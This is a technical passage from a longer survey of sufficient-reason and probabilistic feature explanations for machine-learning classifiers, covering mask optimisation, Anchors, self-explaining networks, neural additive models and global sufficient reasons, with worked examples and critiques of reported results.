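A mask value of 1 keeps a pixel, 0 replaces it with noise, and 0.3 mixes 30% of the original with 70% noise. The method looks for the mask that minimizes

D(s) + λ (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_d)

where λ determines how much each kept feature costs. Because small changes to the mask produce small changes in this total, the program can use gradient descent, which adjusts all the mask values at once in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

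The remaining difficulty is the average in D(s). It equals half the squared difference between Φ(x) and the mean of Φ(y), plus half the variance of Φ(y), so the program needs only the mean and variance of the network's output. It estimates them by passing means and variances through the network one layer at a time, as if the values entering each layer always followed a bell curve. Weighted sums are easy to handle. The other step in each layer replaces negative values with 0, which turns a mean μ and standard deviation σ into a new mean of

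σ f(μ/σ) + μ F(μ/σ)

where f is the standard bell curve and F(z) is the area under it to the left of z. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the new mean is 0.40 and the new variance is 0.34. Half of the actual values are now exactly 0, so they no longer follow a bell curve, but the program treats them as if they did.

The simpler of two versions also assumes that the neurons in a layer are uncorrelated. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, with a variance of 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true variance of the difference is 0, but this version calculates 2. The other version approximately tracks the correlations.

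### Results on images

Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and on a larger one that sorts color photographs into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy. They compared it with seven other explainers that give each pixel a score. For each explainer, they started from a random image, restored the original pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and measured how quickly the distortion fell.

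On 50 images of digits, the distortion fell fastest with the paper's method. For a 6, the method highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. On 50 photographs, it was best only when few pixels had been restored. The paper presents these results as curves, without stating how many pixels a given precision requires. The test also favors the paper's method, because it measures the quantity that the method minimizes.

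*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) generalized the approach by estimating the distortion as an average over random samples, which works for any model whose output changes smoothly with its input. Despite the title, the method requires more than the model's answers, because gradient descent depends on how the output responds to tiny changes in the mask. A service that returns only "approved" or "refused" doesn't provide this information.

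They also allow other ways of filling in the missing parts. They suggest using a second network to generate plausible content, because noise and blurring produce images unlike anything in the training data. The mask can also apply to something other than pixels, such as the frequencies in a sound recording.

The measure of distortion matters too. Networks usually compute a raw score for each class and convert these scores into probabilities. If a completion raises every raw score by 5, the probabilities don't change, but the squared difference in each class's raw score is 25. Measuring distortion on probabilities avoids this problem.

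### From a mask back to a set

A good mask can give a poor set of features. For example, suppose a model with ten features returns class 1 only if all of them are at least 0.4. All ten are 1 in the instance, and the random values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A mask of 0.4 everywhere keeps every blended value at 0.4 or above, so the distortion is 0. With λ = 0.1, no other mask gives a lower total. But if the program then keeps only features with mask values above 0.5, it returns the empty set, whose precision is 1/1,024.

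For an actual set, a low distortion does imply a minimum precision. Suppose the model chooses the class when its score is at least 0.5. A completion can change the decision only if its score is more than Φ(x) − 0.5 below the original one. Each such completion adds at least half the square of that margin to the distortion before averaging, so

share of exceptions ≤ 2 D(S) / (Φ(x) − 0.5)²

At a distortion of 0.004, at most 5% of completions can be exceptions if the score is 0.9, but up to 80% can be if the score is 0.6. The bound also requires the set's true distortion, which the layer-by-layer calculation only approximates, with no limit on the error.

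There is also no guarantee on the size of the feature set, because gradient descent stops when no small change to the mask helps, even though a much better mask may exist. It is therefore best to use the mask to rank the features. A program can add features from the highest mask value down until the sampled precision reaches δ, then measure the final set's precision again on fresh samples.

### How Anchors builds a rule

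Anchors, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, needs only the model's outputs. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one feature value at a time. At each step it estimates the precision of many candidate rules and keeps the best few to extend. It stops when a rule reaches the target precision, 95% by default, with enough confidence.

To avoid wasting samples on poor candidate rules, Anchors uses a method designed for multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is treated as a machine, and each sampled input gives a reward of 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. Anchors keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate and next samples the candidates whose ranking is least certain. If three candidates have estimates of 60%, 91% and 93% after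 100 samples each, nearly all further samples go to the last two.

Among the rules that reach the target, Anchors searches for the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. For yes/no features under a uniform distribution, a rule with k features covers 1/2^k of the inputs, so shorter rules have greater coverage. In other cases, a longer rule can cover more inputs than a shorter one. If 90% of applicants are citizens, 80% have a job and these facts are independent, a rule with both conditions covers 72% of applicants, far more than a rule with a single condition that only 5% meet.

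Anchors generates inputs near the instance by changing the instance, and measures precision on them. For text, it can replace words with similar ones.

As Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, the method grows the rule step by step until it reaches the target, with no guarantee that the result will be close to the shortest rule.

### Checking Anchors by exact counting

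In the comparison on decision trees described earlier, Izza and colleagues gave Anchors uniformly distributed data and then calculated the exact precision of its rules. The table compares the results with those of deletion. Both methods had a target of 95%, and all figures are averages.

| Dataset | Features, Anchors | Precision, Anchors | Features, deletion | Precision, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
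| kr-vs-kp | 3.6 | 97.3% | 4.0 | 98.1% |
| adult | 10.0 | 93.7% | 6.3 | 98.6% |
| dermatology | 13.1 | 87.2% | 4.1 | 99.7% |
| soybean | 19.2 | 75.0% | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| letter | 13.7 | 66.3% | 8.0 | 99.5% |
| spambase | 28.0 | 65.3% | 3.8 | 96.5% |
| texture | 17.5 | 31.6% | 5.4 | 99.4% |

On six of the seven datasets, Anchors kept more features than deletion but had lower precision. It was also much slower, taking almost 14 minutes per explanation on spambase, where deletion took about a hundredth of a second.

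Izza and colleagues conclude that Anchors cannot provide precise and short explanations, but the first row, kr-vs-kp, is an exception. There, Anchors' rules averaged 97.3% precision and used fewer features than the solver's explanations, which averaged 3.9 features. Some of these rules may have fallen below 95% precision, while the solver's explanations never do. The solver also considered only features on the instance's path through the tree, so it may have missed shorter explanations.

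They also object that between 17% and 86% of the features Anchors chose, depending on the dataset, were not on that path. But features off the path can also help to fix the decision, so choosing them is not always a mistake.

The test has other limits. Izza and colleagues were promoting exact methods, and they argue that nobody should use explainers like Anchors when the stakes are high. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to use variations of the instance that it generates itself, and it may not sample uniformly even when given uniform data. The low figures are strong evidence against applying its 95% to uniform completions, but they don't measure how often its rules hold on the samples it would draw itself. Anchors is also unnecessary for decision trees, because exact counting is fast. For a large network, the realistic alternatives are other sampling methods.

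### Networks that produce their own explanations

Another option is to train the network to give a short explanation with every prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, add a second output to the network, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The explanation consists of the features with values of at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each example twice, first as it is and then with other values in place of the features outside the explanation. The training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

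- one for predicting the wrong class;
- one for changing the prediction on the second pass;
- one for the size of the explanation.

In the probabilistic version, random values replace the missing features. The table compares this version with Anchors on images of digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDB) and pairs of sentences (SNLI). Faithfulness is the share of test cases in which the prediction stayed the same when random values replaced the missing features.

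| Data | Features kept, self-explaining | Faithfulness | Features kept, Anchors | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.65% | 99.1% | 9.0% | 91.1% |
| IMDB | 49.7% | 95.7% | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| SNLI | 53.7% | 95.4% | 10% | 35.2% |

Explaining a digit adds only about a millionth of a second. Accuracy rose by 0.36% on the digits and fell by less than 1% on the texts. But the explanations of texts were long, keeping about half the words.

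The two methods explained different networks. Anchors explained ordinary networks, which had not been trained on inputs with random values mixed in, while the self-explaining networks had been trained on such inputs.

This practice may also account for the explanations of digits that keep only about five of 784 pixels, too few to show a digit's shape. The network may have learned to treat certain pixels as a code for the class when the other pixels are noise. Such an explanation would be sufficient for this network, but a reader would learn little from it about why the image looks like a 7.

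The guarantee is only statistical and covers the test set as a whole. Even with a faithfulness of 99.1%, the explanations for some images may have low precision, so anyone who relies on a particular explanation should measure its precision separately.

Bassan and colleagues also trained a version for a stricter standard, in which the decision should stay the same under any small change to the free pixels. During training, an attack program searched for changes that would alter the prediction. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the explanations kept 0.46% of the input and were faithful in 80.9% of cases, while accuracy fell by 4.7%. Anchors was faithful in 88.9% of cases but kept 20% of the input. Even this stricter version's explanations aren't guaranteed to meet the standard, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no other would succeed.

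### Strict explanations for neural additive models

Strict guarantees are easier to obtain for a network with a simple structure. A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + ... + f_n(x_n)

It returns class 1 if the total is at least 0. Each f_i can be a complicated curve, but the effect of one feature never depends on another.

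*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find minimum explanations for these models. The explanations are strict, with no δ, but the guarantee covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance.

Like the method for linear models at δ = 1, this one ranks features by how far a change in each could push the total toward the other class, and keeps them starting from the top. The lowest point of each feature's curve is hard to find, and sampling might miss it, so the program uses a verifier, a tool that can prove that a network's output never falls below a given value in a region. By testing one value after another, the program narrows down the lowest point of each curve until the order of the features is clear. A binary search then finds how many features to keep, and the verifier confirms that they are enough.

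On a breast cancer dataset, the minimum explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find. Deletion left 16.3 features and took more than ten minutes, even when it tested the features in a carefully chosen order. On the CREDIT dataset, deletion's explanations were nearly as short, at 3.82 features against 3.76, but took three times as long to find. On the FICO HELOC credit dataset, the new method was slower than deletion, at 318 seconds against 250, but its explanations had 5.6 features instead of 9.5.

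Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each request to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations of about three features, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. The rest are not reliable as strict explanations, though many could still have high precision, because a dip that fits between two neighboring samples takes up very little of a feature's range.

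The method needs access to the model's weights, and it doesn't extend directly to δ below 1, where ranking features by their largest possible effect can give the wrong order. It also can't explain an existing network that isn't additive, so someone has to choose an additive model in advance and accept that it cannot represent interactions between features.

### Linear explanations with a probabilistic guarantee

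Koriche and colleagues' method needs only the model's outputs. It explains a prediction with a linear function rather than a set of features. The function has at most k nonzero weights, and its value at the instance must equal the model's output. The weights show the direction and size of each feature's effect. In one of their examples, an interest rate of 8% breaks down into 11 percentage points for a short credit history and minus 3 for low debts.

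Such an explanation covers every input that gives the linear function the same value as the instance does. For a classifier, the *relevance error* is the share of these inputs that receive a different class from the instance. If the weights can't cancel one another out, the covered inputs are exactly the completions of the k features, so the relevance error is 1 minus the precision.

Since the relevance error is hard to minimize directly, they minimize the *fidelity error*, which measures how far the linear function is from the model's output over all inputs near the instance. As described earlier, "near" means that each feature keeps the instance's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). They prove that

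relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

This is because the covered inputs include all those that share the k features, which together have probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. On the covered inputs, the linear function equals the model's output for the instance, so its error there is the relevance error. If that error were large, the average error over all inputs would be large too.

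With k = 5 and σ = 1, the factor is 4.8, so a fidelity error of 0.01 guarantees a relevance error below 5%. Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks trained on 16 datasets, eight of them for classification, using 5,000 samples per explanation. For the classifiers, the average fidelity error was never below 0.1, so the bound allows about half or more of the covered inputs to be exceptions. The measured relevance errors were far lower, at 0.7% for credit approval, 9.4% for census records and 22.5% for Nomao, the worst of the eight.

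Sampling weakens the guarantee further, because the fidelity error is only an estimate. For 100 features, their theorem requires about 2.9 million samples to estimate that error to within 0.1. That margin alone, multiplied by 4.8, allows a relevance error of 48%. Reducing the relevance error to 5% would take about 100 times as many samples.

The method still had a lower relevance error than LIME on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. LIME is a popular explainer that also fits a linear function near the instance but doesn't require it to match the model's output there. For a particular explanation, however, measuring the relevance error directly gives a much better guarantee than the theorem does.

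### What a user can certify with queries alone

A proposed set of features can be checked by sampling, whether it came from a mask, from Anchors or from a guess. Suppose a program proposes five of 30 yes/no features as the explanation of a refusal. The user keeps those five fixed and draws 1,000 fresh inputs with the other 25 set uniformly at random, and the model refuses 980 of them. With 95% confidence, the precision is above 97%. Another 1,000 random inputs, with no features fixed, give an estimate of the base rate. The user can also check whether the set is locally minimal by dropping each of the five features in turn.

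For a set this small, the user can also use queries to show that no smaller set would suffice. The user draws 1.2 million uniformly random inputs and runs the model once on each. About one in 16 of them, or 75,000, agree with the instance on any four given features, and these serve as random completions of that four-feature set. The user can therefore test all 31,931 sets of four features or fewer with the same inputs. By the sampling bound, with the permitted risk divided among the sets, about 70,000 completions per set are enough to estimate every precision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If all the estimates are below δ − 0.01, the user can conclude with the same confidence that no smaller set reaches δ.

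This stops being practical as explanations grow, because each additional feature doubles the number of random inputs needed. Suppose the explanation keeps 20 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white image. Only about two in a million random images match the original on a given set of 19 pixels, and there are more than 10^37 such sets to rule out. The user can still certify that the 20 pixels are enough and that dropping any one of them would bring the precision below δ, but can't tell whether ten other pixels would have been enough.

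## One set of features for the whole model

Every explanation so far concerns a single decision. A regulator or a lender's own risk team may instead want to know which features matter to the model as a whole. *Unifying Formal Explanations* extends the δ-sufficient reason to this case. Choose a set S of features, draw an input x at random, keep its values on S, and draw the other features again. If the new input z receives the same prediction as x with probability at least δ, S is a *global δ-sufficient reason*. The probability is the precision of S averaged over all inputs, called here its *global value*:

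v(S) = average over x of Pr(M(z) = M(x), given that z agrees with x on S)

The explanation lists features, such as income and debts, without their values, because the values differ between inputs. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses the term "global sufficient reason" differently, to mean a condition that guarantees a particular class for every input that meets it. For example, "income below 20,000" is a global sufficient reason for refusal if every applicant with an income below 20,000 is refused.

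### Why averaging restores monotonicity

For a single input, keeping one more feature can lower the precision. The average over all inputs can't fall in this way.

To see why, take a two-class model and all the inputs that share certain values on S. Let p be the share of this group in class 1. An input drawn from the group is in class 1 with probability p, and its precision is then p. With probability 1 − p it is in class 0, and its precision is 1 − p. The average precision in the group is therefore

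p² + (1 − p)²

This is 1/2 when the group is evenly split and 1 when all its members get the same class. Fixing another feature splits the group into two parts, with shares p₁ and p₀ that average to p. The function is convex (its curve bends upwards), so its average over the two parts is at least its value at p. If a fraction w of the group has the new feature at 1, the increase is 2w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)², which is never negative. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves the same for any number of classes, for continuous features and for any distribution, including those with dependent features.

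Deletion failed on the input (1, 1, 1) for the rule that is positive unless exactly two of three features are 1. The same rule shows the difference under uniform completion.

| Features fixed | Share of positives in each group | Global value | Precision for (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 | 0.531 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1/2, 3/4 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

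Fixing the first feature lowers the precision by 1/8 for three of the eight inputs, including (1, 1, 1), and raises it by 1/8 for the other five. The global value therefore rises by 2/8 × 1/8, or about 0.031.

### Minimal sets in polynomial time

Since the global value never falls when features are added, the earlier proof for δ = 1 now holds at every δ, and deletion gives a subset-minimal set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* removes the least costly feature at each step. (The printed pseudocode stops as soon as any one removal would bring the value below δ, but the proof requires it to continue until every removal would.)

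For decision trees with independent features, the global value is a sum over pairs of leaves with the same class. Each pair's term is a product of one factor per feature. For a fixed feature, the factor is the probability that it takes a value both leaves allow, and for a free feature, it is the probability of a value the first leaf allows times the probability of a value the second allows. The number of pairs is at most the square of the number of leaves, or a million for a tree with 1,000 leaves, so deletion takes polynomial time. Finding a subset-minimal set for a single input, however, is hard even for these trees.

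For neural networks, tree ensembles and other black boxes, the polynomial-time result requires the inputs to come from a dataset. The program can run the model once on each record, group the records by their values on S and count the classes in each group.

This takes little computation, but sparse data can be as misleading here as it is for single inputs. Suppose a model uses only one yes/no feature and ignores 14 others, and all 15 are fair coin tosses. The 14 ignored features have a true global value of 0.5. But they have 16,384 possible combinations, so in a sample of 10,000 records, many records are alone in their groups. Each of these has a precision of 1, which raises the measured value to about 0.87.

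*Unifying Formal Explanations* contrasts this result with the NP-hardness of finding a subset-minimal set for one input of a neural network or tree ensemble, even with a dataset of a single record. But the two results fill in the free features differently. In the hardness proof, the instance is all 1s and the record all 0s, and the free features take the record's values even though the record doesn't match the instance on any kept feature. The global result uses only records that match the instance on the kept features. Cooper and Amgoud showed that with this requirement, the strict version for one input also takes polynomial time. The contrast for decision trees doesn't have this mismatch.

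At δ = 1 there is exactly one subset-minimal global set, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that it contains every feature that is necessary for at least one input. When δ is below 1, there can be many. For example, if a model returns the majority value of 21 yes/no features, all sets of the same size have the same global value, so a suitable δ makes each of the 352,716 sets of 11 features subset-minimal.

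### Approximating the smallest set

If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, which here means that a feature adds more when other features are already fixed. In the three-feature rule, the successive gains are 1/32, 1/16 and 3/8. (The greedy methods for single inputs described earlier use the same property for a quantity that falls as features are added, where it means diminishing returns.)

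Increasing returns are bad for a greedy search that adds one feature at a time, because a feature may look useless until the features it works with have been added. *Unifying Formal Explanations* bounds how far the greedy result can be from the smallest set. The bound contains the term 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the *curvature*, a measure of how much a feature's gain can grow. The paper's ratio for κ is inverted for a supermodular function. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) gives a standard version, in which κ is 1 minus the smallest ratio of a feature's first gain to a later one. For the three-feature rule, κ is then 11/12 and the term is 12, so the bound is too loose to be useful with only three features.

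The problem is worse for parity rules, whose output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Adding a feature produces no gain until the last one is added, so the term is infinite. The proof's first step, removing redundant features, is meant to exclude such cases, but it relies on the false assumption that a feature with no gain on its own is redundant.

The bound also assumes that the inputs come from a dataset whose features are exactly independent. Such a dataset must contain every combination of the feature values that occur in it. With 20 yes/no features that vary, the dataset needs at least 1,048,576 records.

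### Features whose change flips the decision

The same paper defines the opposite kind of explanation. A *δ-contrastive reason* for an input is a set of features that, when redrawn at random while all the others keep their values, changes the prediction with probability at least δ. Redrawing S means fixing everything outside S, so

contrastive value of S = 1 − precision of the features outside S

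In the four-feature example from the first section, features 1 and 3 together have a precision of 1/4 for the instance (1, 1, 0, 1), so redrawing features 2 and 4 changes the class with probability 3/4. Redrawing only feature 2 or only feature 4 changes it with probability 1/2, and redrawing only feature 1 or only feature 3 never changes it. The precision of a sufficient reason measures how likely the decision is to stay the same while the reason's features are fixed, and a contrastive reason identifies features that can change the decision when they are redrawn.

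*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses the strict form of this link, in which a set is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. Strict contrastive reasons need only one change that flips the prediction, so they correspond to any probability above 0, not to δ = 1 as *Unifying Formal Explanations* suggests.

The global contrastive value again averages over all inputs and keeps the same relation to sufficiency. It is therefore monotone too, and with independent features it has diminishing returns, which suits greedy search. When the features are independent and the inputs are drawn from a dataset, the greedy set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

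However, a threshold of δ = 0.95 is too high for any two-class model to have a global contrastive reason. If a model puts a share q of all inputs in class 1, even redrawing every feature changes the prediction with probability only 2q(1 − q). This is never more than 1/2, and it is 6% for the earlier lender that refuses 31 of 32 profiles.

### Learning the best set from queries

Koriche and Bounia set a limit k on the number of features instead of fixing the threshold. Their algorithm looks for the set of at most k features with the highest global value. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it must choose inputs and read the resulting class. The model must have two classes, and each feature must have a finite number of values. The features must also be independent, with known probabilities that are all above 0.

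The method rests on Fourier analysis. Koriche and Bounia write the two classes as 1 and −1 and split the model's output into components. For yes/no features, there is one component for each set of features, and it captures the effect of exactly that combination. The squared sizes of the components, called their energy, add up to 1. If W(K) is the total energy of the components that involve only features in K, then

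v(K) = (1 + W(K)) / 2

In the three-feature rule, the constant component, the single features and the pairs each have an energy of 1/16, and the combination of all three features has 9/16. Two features therefore have W = 4/16 and a global value of 0.625, as in the table. More than half of the energy counts toward W only when all three features are fixed.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. It searches for the large components by dividing them into ever smaller groups and discarding every group whose estimated energy is low. Since the energies add up to 1, only a limited number of groups can survive at each stage.
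2. It drops the features that have little energy in combinations of at most k features.
3. It tries every set of up to k of the remaining features.

With a chosen level of confidence, the result is within ε of the best possible global value. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have. No comparable guarantee is known for single inputs to a neural network.

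Koriche and Bounia compared their method with greedy search, first on artificial models. When the class was the parity of a few hidden features, their method found the best set in all 130 runs, while greedy search found it in 7 of the 120 runs with at least two hidden features.

On neural networks trained on nine public datasets, the difference was small. The features were reduced to between 8 and 20 yes/no tests, and k ranged from 1 to 5. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search in 211, but greedy search was never more than 0.018 below the best value. Greedy search took less than a second, while the Fourier method took 4 to 41 minutes at k = 5.

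These experiments used ε = 0.35, which guarantees little when every global value is between 0.5 and 1, and 100 times fewer samples than the theory requires. Even so, with 20 features and k = 5, the method queried the model about 35 billion times, although the model has only 1,048,576 possible inputs. Running the model on every input, as Koriche and Bounia did to find the true optimum, takes far less computation. With around 60 features, running every input is impossible, but their method took several hours and no feature passed the second step. Greedy search is therefore the sensible first choice for real models, unless there is reason to suspect that features matter only in combination.

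### What an auditor can learn from a global set

Suppose a lender says that its model decides mainly on income and debts. An auditor can measure the global value of these two features and compare it with the value of the empty set, which may already be high. For the lender that refuses 31 of 32 profiles, the empty set has a value of 0.94.

The auditor can then add the applicant's postcode and see whether the value rises. If the features are redrawn independently, any true rise proves that the model uses the postcode. With realistic, dependent data, the value can rise even if the model ignores the added feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* gives an example in which the model uses only feature 1, but fixing feature 2 raises the global value from 0.52 to 0.60 because the two are correlated. In either case, the absence of a rise doesn't prove that the model ignores the postcode, since the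 postcode may matter only together with a feature that isn't in the set.

Redrawing features independently can produce impossible inputs. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the best three features were being over 31, being under 25 and having more than two prior offenses. The calculation treats the two age features as independent, so some of its random defendants are both over 31 and under 25.

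The global value for those three features was 0.862. For a two-class model, a value of 1 - e means that between e/2 and e of all inputs get a different decision from most inputs with the same feature values. Here, that is 7% to 14% of inputs. The auditor should therefore ask for the share of each class in all eight groups, which also shows which class each feature makes more likely.

A set of features with a high average precision can still explain a few people's decisions badly. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income except those from one postcode, and refuses everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, and 1% of each income group live in that postcode. Income alone then has a global value of 0.99. But for a high-income applicant from that postcode, income has a precision of only 0.01, because 99% of people with a high income are approved. The strict sufficient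 reason for this refusal is the postcode, which the global set leaves out.
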